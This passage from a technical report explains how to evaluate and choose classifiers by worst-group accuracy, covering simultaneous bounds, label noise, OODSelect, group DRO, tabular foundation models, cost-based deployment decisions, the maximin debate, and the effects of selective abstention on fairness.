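The method allows for the largest difference in any group, so all the limits hold at once with about 95% confidence. The evaluator can therefore pick out the worst group after seeing the results, provided it belongs to the family of groups chosen at the start. That family can be infinite, such as every possible age range.

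In one example, Cherian and Candès tested a model that produced ranges meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time. They used 4,000 artificial cases and checked 1,275 intervals of the input variable. With 95% confidence, the ranges contained the true answer at least 80.2% of the time in every interval that covered a fifth of the input's span.

Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging weak groups than for certifying good ones, because a false alarm usually does less harm than false reassurance. When flagging, they limit the expected share of flags that are false, for example to 10%. They tested this on records of 6,781 people scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They looked for groups in which the tool wrongly rated people as high-risk at least five percentage points more often than average. Earlier work had found such a gap for African-American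 defendants. Cherian and Candès traced it to younger African-American defendants, and also flagged nearly every other group of people under 25.

The guarantee requires independent cases that were not used in training, a measure with a limited range (such as right or wrong), and a family of groups that is not too complex. It is exact only for large samples. In simulations with 100 to 400 cases, limits that should have held for all groups at once 90% of the time did so only 81% to 87% of the time. With 1,600 cases, they did so 88% to 91% of the time. Very small groups get such wide limits that an evaluator can rarely certify them.

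### Wrong labels in hard subsets

All these methods treat the recorded labels as correct, but wrong labels tend to collect in the subsets where a classifier appears weakest. Suppose a two-class classifier correctly classifies 97% of 10,000 scans, and 2% of the labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the classifier's errors. The classifier will appear to make 488 mistakes, but in 194 of them (40%) the classifier is right and the label is wrong. If the classifier were right on 99% of the scans, wrong labels would account for 67% of its apparent mistakes.

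Slice discovery can therefore pick up wrong labels, just as a search for a hard split can. In practice, the wrong labels may be more concentrated, because a faint or blurred scan is hard for both the classifier and the doctor who labels it. Larger samples do not help, since they only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading accuracy.

To test for this, an evaluator can ask experts to relabel a random sample from the hard subset and another from the rest of the data. The evaluator mixes the two samples and hides the original labels and the classifier's answers. At least two experts label each case independently, and a third settles any disagreement. If wrong labels are much more common in the hard subset, they explain part of its low accuracy. Even if the experts find no wrong labels in a sample of 60, up to about 5% of the labels in the group it came from could still be wrong.

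The relabelled sample must include cases where the classifier agreed with the original label. Suppose the classifier scores 60% on a hard subset of 100 scans, and experts relabel them all. They find that the original label was wrong for 15 of the 40 apparent mistakes and for 5 of the 60 apparently correct answers, so the corrected accuracy is 70%. If they had checked only the apparent mistakes, they would have got 75%, because every correction would have favoured the classifier.

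Some cases will stay in dispute even after a third opinion. The evaluator can calculate accuracy twice, first counting the classifier as wrong on all of these cases and then as right on all of them. If 8 of the 100 scans are in dispute and the classifier is right about 65 of the other 92, its accuracy is between 65% and 73%. A wide range means the experts need a clearer definition of the disease, or a better test for it, before anyone can say how well the classifier does on that subset.

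## How model comparisons change when worst accuracy is reported

Evaluators often use test results to choose between classifiers. If the classifier with the highest overall accuracy is also the best on every important group, worst-group accuracy might change how much people trust it but not which classifier they choose. Model rankings often stay much the same when the data change, but there are serious exceptions.

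### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested each model on familiar data, meaning held-out cases from the same source as its training data, and on new data from a different source. They then plotted one accuracy against the other, stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. On most datasets the points lay close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the line explains:

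| Familiar data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A recreation of the same dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | A recreation of the same dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Worst region, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, models first trained on ImageNet | Other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

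In the satellite-image experiment described earlier, the models with the best average accuracy tended to do best even on the worst group. The order was not exact, since two models with the same average accuracy differed by five points in Africa.

Miller and colleagues also prove that such a line appears in a simple mathematical model, where each of two classes is a round cloud of points and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. If there are many attributes, then approximately

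Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into standard deviations of a normal distribution, α is the factor by which the distance between the clouds changes, and γ is the factor by which their spread changes. If the distance shrinks to 70% and the spread stays the same, a classifier that scores 95% on familiar data will score about 87.5% on new data, and one that scores 90% will score about 81.5%, so the first classifier is still more accurate.

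The proof assumes that the change in the data does not depend on the models. Someone who knows the models could choose new data on which the pattern fails.

It also failed on one real medical dataset, even though nobody had chosen the data to break it. The models had to find tumours in tissue samples from a hospital outside the training data, where staining and imaging were different. Models that scored 95% on samples from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The results still varied widely when averaged over ten training runs of each model. A hospital that chose among these models by their accuracy elsewhere could easily have picked one that didn't work on its own patients' samples.

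### OODSelect

Even when the line fits well, it describes an average over all the new data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for subsets of the new data on which the models that are better on familiar data do worse. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of different models on the familiar data, and measure each one's accuracy on held-out familiar cases.
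2. Test every model on every new case, and record which answers are right.
3. Choose a subset size, S, and search for the S new cases on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with accuracy on familiar data.
4. Calculate the correlation again using models that played no part in the search.

There are far too many subsets to try them all in step 3. The program instead gives each case a weight between 0 and 1, and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce

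correlation + λ × (S − sum of the weights)²

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose among its results, and 20% for the final test.

Their most striking result came from 1,800 models that judged whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality. The models learned from four public collections, and the new data were 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across all the new X-rays, the correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86. On a chosen subset of 55,000, it was −0.60. A separate set of results, which covers many subset sizes, puts it at −0.46:

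| X-rays selected | Share of new data | Chosen by OODSelect | Chosen at random | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | 10% | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 45,000 | 63% | −0.91 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 | 100% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The subsets were smaller in other datasets. Salaudeen and colleagues looked for the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. It contained about a quarter of the new images in a set of wildlife photographs, but only 6% in a test of recognising objects in sketches.

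### How much the reversal proves

With only two models, it is easy to reverse the ranking on most of the data. Suppose one model gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and another gets 930. The first is right on 50 cases that the second gets wrong, and the second is right on 30 that the first gets wrong. If an evaluator removes 21 of those 50 cases, the second model is ahead on the remaining 979, or 97.9% of the data.

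OODSelect's task is harder because a single subset has to reverse the order of many models, including some that weren't used in the search. Random subsets of the same size kept the usual positive correlation. When the researchers left whole families of networks out of the search, the reversal on the chest X-rays weakened but did not disappear. The selected images must therefore have something in common that affects many models in a similar way.

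But the final test ran new models on the same patients. OODSelect returns a list of X-rays but no rule for deciding whether a new patient's X-ray belongs on it. Salaudeen and colleagues compared the list with the patient records and found that a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was more common among the selected X-rays (68%) than in the full set (61%). That difference is too small to identify the subset. It also doesn't show how the models rank on all patients with pleural conditions, which a hospital would have to test separately.

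Wrong labels could explain part of the reversal. In a two-class task, a model that correctly classifies 90% of the mislabelled cases will score 10% on them, while one that correctly classifies 80% will score 20%, so the better model looks worse. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their method does not simply pick out difficult or mislabelled images, because the correlation on the most often misclassified images is usually near zero. On the X-rays, however, it fell to −0.44, so it would be worth having experts relabel a sample of the selected images.

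A correlation also doesn't show how large the differences in accuracy are. Suppose one model is one point less accurate than another on 77% of the cases and eight points more accurate on the rest, which makes it about one point better overall. If all the models differed in this way, the correlation between overall accuracy and accuracy on the larger subset could be strongly negative, yet choosing the model with the best average would lower accuracy for the patients in that subset by only one point.

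*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an MIT EECS news article, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". These percentages match the largest subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. If accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the better of two models on familiar data does worse on the subset about 60% of the time when the correlation is −0.3, and about 70% of the time when it is −0.6. The best model would probably be below average on such a subset, but it need not be the worst. The claim fits smaller subsets better, such as the chosen 30,000 X-rays, where the correlation was −0.99 and the order of the models was almost completely reversed.

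### Language models as classifiers

Salaudeen and colleagues also trained 710 language models, ranging from BERT to GPT-2, to label online comments as toxic or not toxic. They tested the models on 52,823 new comments that differed from the training data in the groups of people they concerned. Across the models, accuracy on all the new comments had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy on familiar comments. On a chosen subset of 25,000, just under half, the correlation was −0.96, so models that did better on familiar comments tended to do worse on the subset. On random subsets of that size, the correlation stayed at 0.98.

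A few unusually good or bad models can strongly affect a correlation. Rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, was 0.90 on all the comments and −0.73 on the chosen subset, so the reversal holds but is weaker than the correlation of −0.96. The models are also small and older, and the researchers trained them for this one task, so the result may not apply to newer models that classify comments by following a written instruction.

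Some evidence suggests that the reversal depends on the models' training data. Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that match images to written descriptions, without training them on the familiar data. On the subsets OODSelect chose, these models' correlations were all positive, from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn that this does not make such models robust, because the models may never have seen any of the familiar or new images, or all of those images may already have been in their training data.

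*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares vision-language models' overall accuracy on ImageNet, which developers usually use to evaluate larger versions, with their worst-group accuracy on two other tests. In one, the model identifies hair colour in CelebA photographs. In the other, it classifies a car as an urban or a country type, and both the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can mislead it. As the title indicates, making the models larger does not solve the problem of bias.

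### Reversals on a hard split and in ensembles

Smaller experiments have produced reversals too. In Recaido and Kovalerchuk's breast cancer tests, the eight learning methods ranked differently on the 68 hard tumours than in ordinary cross-validation, as the results for five of them show:

| Learning method | Average in cross-validation | Accuracy on the hard tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 97.2% | 82.3% |
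| Support vector machine | 97.1% | 80.8% |
| Logistic regression | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| Naive Bayes | 96.1% | 86.7% |
| Decision tree | 94.7% | 82.5% |

Naive Bayes was sixth of the eight in cross-validation but came first on the hard tumours. The decision tree moved from last place to second. The differences in accuracy are small, however. Naive Bayes got 59 of the 68 hard tumours right and nearest neighbours got 56, so another set of hard tumours might have given a different winner.

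Even if the difference is real, naive Bayes is not necessarily the better choice. It was 1.1 points worse on the ordinary mix of tumours and 4.4 points better on the hard ones. A clinic would need roughly one extra hard case for every four ordinary ones before naive Bayes had the higher overall accuracy. A clinic that cares most about missed cancers would also need to know which kinds of mistake each method made, because missed cancers and false alarms count equally in these figures.

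Combining several models into an ensemble usually raises overall accuracy, but Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) found in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* that doing so can lower accuracy on the hardest images. They trained 70 small networks on CIFAR-10 and called a test image easy if more than two thirds of the networks classified it correctly, and hard if fewer than one third did. About 60% of the images were easy and 18.5% were hard. Combining the networks raised accuracy on the easy images and on the whole test set, but lowered it on the hard images.

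Majority voting causes this. If seven of ten networks recognise an image, voting raises accuracy on it from an average of 70% to 100%. If only three recognise it and the other seven all call it a truck, voting lowers accuracy on it from an average of 30% to zero.

This result follows almost directly from the researchers' choice of hard images, which were the ones most of the same networks got wrong. The loss was also small in absolute terms, because single networks scored only about 10% on these images, no better than guessing among ten classes. A developer who wants to know whether an ensemble lowers accuracy on an important group should test it on a group defined in advance, such as images taken at night.

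### Training for the worst group

Developers can also train a model specifically to do better on its worst group. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues proposed in the same study as the Waterbirds photographs. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all cases, so a group that makes up 1% of the data has little influence. Group DRO looks instead for

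min over models of (max over groups of the group's average loss)

The training procedure, as Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, describe it, works as follows:

1. Give every group the same weight.
2. Calculate the model's average loss on each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets the speed of change, and rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
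4. Adjust the model to reduce the weighted loss, and repeat from step 2.

Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. After one update, their weights are 48% and 52%. If the losses stayed the same for 20 updates, the weights would be 17% and 83%. In practice, the second group's loss falls as its weight grows. A common version also adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n cases, to give small groups extra weight. If C is 5, this adds 0.5 for a group of 100 but only 0.05 for a group of 10,000.

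A model that concentrates on one group may do worse on others. In Bao and Barzilay's CelebA experiment, for example, the large gain on the worst group came with a drop of almost nine points in average accuracy.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) found that a much simpler approach matched the best specialised methods on worst-group accuracy. They balanced classes or groups before training, either by discarding cases from the larger ones or by giving more weight to cases from the smaller ones. This was also faster and had no extra settings to tune. The Waterbirds training data contain only 56 waterbirds on land, so balancing the four groups by discarding cases would leave 224 of the 4,795 images. Balancing by weight would keep all the images but count each of those 56 birds about 21 times as much as in ordinary training.

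They also found that group labels matter more for choosing among trained models than for the training itself. A developer with limited money for labelling should therefore label the validation data first, with enough cases in each group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested group DRO and several other corrections with only two validation cases in each minority group. Accuracy on two cases can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and the study attributes some of the erratic results to this. In a smile-recognition test, for example, group DRO raised the average accuracy across groups only from 51.3% to 56.3%.

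Better worst-group accuracy does not guarantee that other outputs are reliable for that group. For classifiers that return a set of possible labels, Octadion and colleagues found that using a separate threshold for each group increased how often the worst group's sets contained the correct label far more than robust training did. With those thresholds in place, robust training tended to make the worst group's sets smaller and therefore more useful.

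### Tabular foundation models

*HSFM* (2026) argues that a model often has the information it needs to classify a weak group but uses it badly. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in tabular foundation models. Developers train these models on many tables so that they can make predictions for a new one without further training. One such model, TabPFN, compares a new case with the labelled cases in the table, gives each labelled case a weight, and adds up the weights for each class.

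Kim and colleagues simulated a table in which two large groups made up 90% of the cases and two small groups the rest. For a typical case from a large group, 97% of the weight went to labelled cases from its own group. For a typical case from a small group, only 23% did, so its predicted class depended mostly on cases from other groups. TabPFN's accuracy averaged about 66% across the four groups but was 31% on the worst.

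Their method, DR-TFM, sorts the training cases into clusters within each class, as GEORGE does, and uses these clusters as the groups for group DRO. It retrains only the part of TabPFN that adjusts the weights, about 0.016% of the model. In the simulation, for small-group cases, the typical weight on their own group rose from 23% to 56%.

Kim and colleagues then tested the main version of DR-TFM on five real datasets, including bank marketing calls, credit card defaults and online shopping. They formed four groups from each chosen attribute and the true class. These are the average results:

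| Method | Needs true group labels | Mean accuracy across groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | No | 73.75% | 47.94% |
| TabPFN, ordinary further training | No | 73.89% | 48.00% |
| GEORGE | No | 72.69% | 62.89% |
| DR-TFM | No | 79.31% | 72.57% |
| Group DRO, ordinary neural network | Yes | 76.48% | 71.79% |
| TabICL, equal numbers of examples from each group | Yes | 80.05% | 72.00% |

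TabICL is another tabular foundation model. Giving it a balanced set of examples, with no further training, worked about as well as DR-TFM, although this method needed true group labels. The differences in worst-group accuracy among the last three methods are no larger than the usual variation between training runs.

DR-TFM appears to improve the worst group without lowering the average, but this average is "mean accuracy across groups", which counts every group equally, however small. Suppose that 85% of shopping sessions end without a purchase. A model scores 97% on those sessions and 62% on the ones that end in a purchase, and retraining changes these scores to 88% and 84%. The mean of the two rises from 79.5% to 86%, but overall accuracy falls from about 92% to 87%. Kim and colleagues do not report overall accuracy, so readers would have to calculate it from the groups' real shares to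 see how DR-TFM affects it.

The gains were smaller, and less consistent, when the models had to predict whether people in three US states earned more than $50,000 a year:

| State | TabPFN, mean | TabPFN, worst group | DR-TFM, mean | DR-TFM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 78.19% | 59.87% | 78.81% | 70.36% |
| Michigan | 77.72% | 63.50% | 78.87% | 71.90% |
| Massachusetts | 83.01% | 77.02% | 79.96% | 70.93% |

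In Massachusetts, where worst-group accuracy was already fairly high, both figures fell. Worst-group accuracy also fell when Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts data and tested in Michigan. They suggest that the clusters may not have matched the real groups in that case, because the drop disappeared when they used true group labels.

The number of clusters also affects worst-group accuracy. On the five datasets, using eight clusters per class instead of two lowered DR-TFM's average worst-group accuracy from 72.57% to 61.39%. That was still well above the original TabPFN's 47.94%, but a developer without true group labels could not have measured these accuracies.

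## Reporting the results and deciding whether to deploy

After measuring accuracy by group, a hospital still has to decide which classifier to use, if any. The argument for considering the worst group's accuracy is that high accuracy on common types of scan doesn't help a patient with a rare type. If mistakes on the rare type do serious harm, a high average does little to make up for them.

### Expected cost

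Suppose the hospital tests classifiers A and B on the same 2,000 scans, of which 1,800 are of the common type and 200 of the rare type:

| | Common type | Rare type | Overall accuracy | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 99% (18 mistakes) | 69% (62 mistakes) | 96% | 80 |
| Classifier B | 94.5% (99 mistakes) | 89.5% (21 mistakes) | 94% | 120 |

A makes 40 fewer mistakes than B, so if every mistake does the same harm, the hospital should choose A. But suppose a mistake on a rare scan does c times as much harm as one on a common scan. The total harm is then 18 + 62c for A and 99 + 21c for B. These are equal when c is about 1.98, so B does less harm once a mistake on a rare scan is about twice as bad. That could easily be true if the rare type shows a fast-growing disease.

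The case mix matters too. If all mistakes cost the same and rare scans have a share s, the error rate is 1% + 30% × s for A and 5.5% + 5% × s for B. B makes fewer mistakes once rare scans are more than 18% of the total. Combining the two calculations, B costs less when

c × s/(1 − s) > 0.22

| Share of rare scans | 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B costs less if a rare-scan mistake is at least this many times as costly | 21.7 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

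For any number of groups, the expected harm per case is the sum over groups of share of cases × error rate × harm per mistake. If missed disease and false alarms do different amounts of harm, the hospital calculates the harm from each separately. If it knows how much harm each kind of mistake does and knows its case mix, it should choose the classifier with the lower expected harm, and worst-group accuracy adds nothing to that decision. But the calculation requires each group's error rate, which the hospital cannot work out from overall accuracies of 96% and 94%.

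B's advantage on the rare type is 20.5 points, but with 200 rare scans the margin of error is about 8 points (if the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated). The cost ratio at which B becomes the better choice could therefore be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.2. A hospital that puts the ratio at 2 would need to test more rare scans before it could be confident in either choice.

### When the costs or the case mix are uncertain

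A developer who sells to many clinics may not know how common rare scans will be in each. If accuracy within each type stays the same, A's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 69% to 99%, and B's from 89.5% to 94.5%. At any given clinic, B would be at most 4.5 points less accurate than A, but A could be as much as 20.5 points less accurate than B. That difference is a good reason to prefer B if the developer cannot rule out a clinic that sees mostly rare scans.

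But the developer usually knows something about the clinics' case mix. If rare scans make up between 5% and 15% of cases everywhere, and all mistakes cost the same, A makes fewer mistakes at every clinic, despite its much lower worst-group accuracy. If the share could reach 40%, A's error rate there would be 13% and B's only 7.5%. The useful comparison is therefore across the case mixes that could plausibly occur, which may not include a clinic with only rare scans.

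A developer who can estimate the average share of rare scans across all patients can also work out which classifier would make fewer mistakes in total, because each classifier's error rate rises linearly with that share. At an average of 12%, A would make fewer, even if a few clinics would do better with B. Those clinics can see from the group figures that they are exceptions.

### Whether worst-case rules are too cautious

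In decision theory, maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The best-known argument about it is between the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what position they would have in it. He argued that they would use maximin and so judge economic inequalities by how they affect the worst-off.

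Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd choices. A New Yorker offered a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job, because the plane there might crash. Harsanyi also imagined a doctor with enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under maximin, the doctor must give the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, although the other patient would gain far more. Harsanyi thought people should instead maximise their expected utility, assuming they were equally likely to end up in any position.

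The same problem can arise with classifiers. Suppose the only alternative to A were a classifier that scored 70% on both types of scan. A hospital using maximin would choose the alternative, since A scores only 69% on the rare type. The result would be 2 fewer mistakes on rare scans but 522 more on common ones.

Rawls answered that maximin was meant for the basic structure of a society, not for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi was unconvinced because a country that allocates scarce medical care faces the doctor's dilemma on a large scale. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, also distinguished maximin as a standard of fairness from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defended the standard of fairness without relying on the rule. The distinction also matters for classifiers. A hospital might choose B because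 it does not know its future case mix, or because it thinks patients with rare scans have a claim to adequate care even if they will always be few. Better data on the case mix would address only the first concern.

Rawls did not recommend maximin for uncertain choices in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls named three conditions that make it reasonable:

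1. There is little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
2. The outcome that maximin guarantees is acceptable, and the chooser cares relatively little about gaining more.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

Rawls later gave most weight to the last two conditions. B meets them if the hospital considers 89.5% accuracy adequate and 69% unacceptable. The classifier that scores 70% on everything does not meet them, because its guaranteed result is poor and the hospital would give up a great deal to get it. Rawls also stressed that the choice of a society's basic rules is permanent. A hospital can stop using a classifier, which makes caution less necessary, although stopping will not help a patient whose cancer the classifier has already missed.

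Harsanyi accepted maximin as a useful approximation in practical work, where detailed comparisons of people's utilities may be impossible. So both sides allow worst-group accuracy as a guide when harms or probabilities are hard to estimate. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) takes a similar view and explicitly justifies maximin by uncertainty about the facts.

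Other rules fall between maximin and expected cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes one that gives extra weight to the worst-off group and another that requires every group to reach a minimum level. Under the first, the hospital would count each mistake on a rare scan as, say, three mistakes, which has the same effect as raising c. Under the second, with a minimum of 85% for each type, B would pass and A would fail. If several classifiers passed, the hospital could choose the one with the lowest expected cost. The hospital has to set the minimum before the test, since both classifiers would pass at 65% and neither would at 90%.

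### Levelling down

Another objection is that concern for the worst group can make other people worse off without helping anyone. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases in Black patients than in white ones. Its developer first relabels some Black patients with uncertain predictions as high-risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, the developer can close it by relabelling some white patients as low-risk. The two groups then have equal recall, but more white patients have undiagnosed cancer and no Black patient is better off.

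This happens because many fairness methods look for the most accurate classifier that treats the groups equally by some measure. Changing the classifier's answers in uncertain cases lowers accuracy only slightly, so changing them in both groups is often the way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy. When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, the better-off group's figures fell while the other group's rose. A report that gives only the gap between groups doesn't show that one group's figures fell.

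Levelling down doesn't improve worst-group accuracy. If A's accuracy on the common type fell from 99% to 69%, the gap would disappear, but its worst-group accuracy would stay at 69%, so someone who looked only at that figure would miss the damage. Comparing the second-worst group when the worst figures are tied solves this, and Rawls proposed the same tie-break for comparing societies.

B's lower accuracy on the common type is harder to judge. If the hospital has to use a single classifier, losing 4.5 points on common scans may be the price of gaining 20.5 points on rare ones. But if staff know the type of each scan in advance, they can use A for the common type and B for the rare type. The two would make 39 mistakes between them, compared with 80 for A alone and 120 for B alone. Using B for everything would then harm patients with common scans for no reason. (Choosing a classifier by a patient's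 race or sex may raise legal problems that choosing it by scan type does not.)

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group, such as a recall of at least 90%, instead of equal rates. Lowering one group's recall then never helps to meet the requirement by itself. They tried this on census data by adjusting the threshold for a positive decision separately for men and women. As they raised the minimum rate of positive decisions, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together. Reaching equality this way usually lowers overall accuracy more than simply requiring equal rates. In cancer screening it would also cause more false alarms, so the hospital would need staff and equipment for the extra follow-up tests.

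### Cases that are hard for everyone

A classifier may have low accuracy on a group because the cases are difficult. Before rejecting it, the hospital should find out how accurately its doctors read the same cases. If they correctly read 84% of the 200 rare scans, B's 89.5% would probably be an improvement, even though it is B's worst figure, while A's 69% would clearly be worse. The comparison is fair only if the doctors see the same scans and patient information as the classifiers and are scored against the same true diagnoses.

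The group used to compare people with a system must also not be chosen by who made mistakes on it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how they would treat them. Clinicians working alone were right on 62% of a subset of decisions where an AI system was nearly always wrong. The researchers had chosen this subset for the system's mistakes, so the result doesn't show that clinicians are better than the system in general. If the researchers had chosen decisions that the clinicians got wrong, the system would have looked better.

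Comparing mistakes case by case can show whether people and a classifier complement each other. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) describes a breast cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. The researchers who tested it could not easily explain why. A clinic that replaced its radiologists with the system would miss those cancers, which it could catch by using both.

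### Restricting use and collecting data

A hospital that finds a classifier does poorly on one group can still use it on the others. For example, it could use A only on common scans and leave the rare ones to its doctors. If the doctors are right about 84% of rare scans, there would be 18 mistakes on common scans and 32 on rare ones. The total of 50 mistakes on the 2,000 scans is fewer than either classifier would make alone.

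This works only if someone can recognise the weak group before seeing the true diagnosis. Scan type and scanner model are usually easy to check, but a cluster of similar images found by a computer search may not be. The hospital also has to make sure staff follow the restriction. If a tenth of the rare scans, or 20 scans, went to A by accident, A would make about 6 mistakes on them, while the doctors would make about 3.

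Collecting more data narrows the margin of error and may raise the classifier's accuracy if it had too few examples to learn from. While collecting cases, the hospital can run the classifier and record its answers without showing them to doctors. The hospital should decide in advance how many cases it needs and what result would justify wider use. Otherwise, it could keep testing until it got a good result by luck.

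### Letting the classifier abstain

In many systems, the classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains, leaving the case to a person. This usually raises average accuracy on the cases it answers, but it can widen the accuracy gap between groups.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested the approach on five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays and text, each with a known misleading cue. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more often. On a dataset where the task was to judge how two sentences relate, accuracy on the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered only half the cases. But accuracy on the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 points. On the CelebA face photographs, accuracy on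 the worst group fell. On the other three datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

One of those three was a set of chest X-rays for detecting fluid around the lungs. As with the collapsed lungs described earlier, a classifier can learn to look for the tube that doctors use in treatment. It may then classify untreated patients as healthy with high confidence, and so not refer them.

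Jones and colleagues explain the results with the margin, which equals the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero, both right and wrong. Accuracy on the remaining cases depends on whether the confident answers are mostly right or mostly wrong. They proved that when margins follow a bell curve or one of many other symmetric distributions, abstaining more often steadily raises accuracy that starts above 50% and lowers accuracy that starts below 50%.

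The effect is easy to calculate for three groups whose margins follow bell curves with the same spread. Suppose the classifier abstains whenever its confidence is less than one standard deviation:

| Accuracy without abstaining | Accuracy on answered cases | Share of cases answered |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.95% | 91% |
| 69% | 82% | 37% |
| 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstaining makes the classifier even less accurate on the weakest group. Accuracy improves on the middle group, but the classifier refers 63% of that group's cases to people, compared with 9% in the strongest group. A hospital should therefore measure, for each group, accuracy and the share of cases the classifier answers.

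In experiments by Jones and colleagues, training the classifier to do well on its worst group before adding abstention largely solved the problem. Accuracy on that group then rose consistently as the classifier abstained more often. However, this training needs group labels. If staff can recognise cases from the worst group, a simpler remedy is to refer all of them, however confident the classifier is.

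Referrals are spread more unevenly across groups in some systems than in others. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warns that abstention based on confidence disproportionately affects small subgroups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested three models that track what school students know, set to abstain on about a fifth of cases. Abstention rates were similar across genders, at 19% to 22%, but rose from 15–18% for younger students to 22–29% for older ones. The paper's explanation is that the models abstained more on harder cases.

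Being referred for human review more often can itself be a disadvantage. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) discusses lenders that use AI to assess loan applications, where predictions tend to be less certain for groups with sparse or incomplete credit histories. If the system abstains when it is uncertain, people in these groups will more often face a slower manual review whose outcome depends on the loan officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that showing the uncertain prediction with a warning is safer under British discrimination law than abstaining, but they do not claim that it leads to better decisions.

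### What people do with referred cases

Referring a case helps only if the person who receives it makes a better decision than the classifier would. *READY or Not* points out that the share of cases referred does not show what happens to them, and recommends evaluating the classifier and its human reviewers as one system. Developers often estimate the combined result by assuming that people are as accurate on cases the classifier refers to them as they are when working alone.

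Jabbour and colleagues tested that assumption. Each clinician treated three patients without AI. For another six, they saw either all the system's predictions or only some of them, with a message that the model "defers to you" on the rest. The researchers knew the true diagnoses and withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. These are the results for the decisions affected:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
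|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| With the mostly wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| With those predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level of clinicians working alone, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not one. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the drop in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The drop in accuracy was larger among clinicians who had never used such tools (13 points) than among those who had (2 points), but the study was too small to test that difference. The study was an online survey with written cases, which may not reflect how clinicians behave on a real ward.

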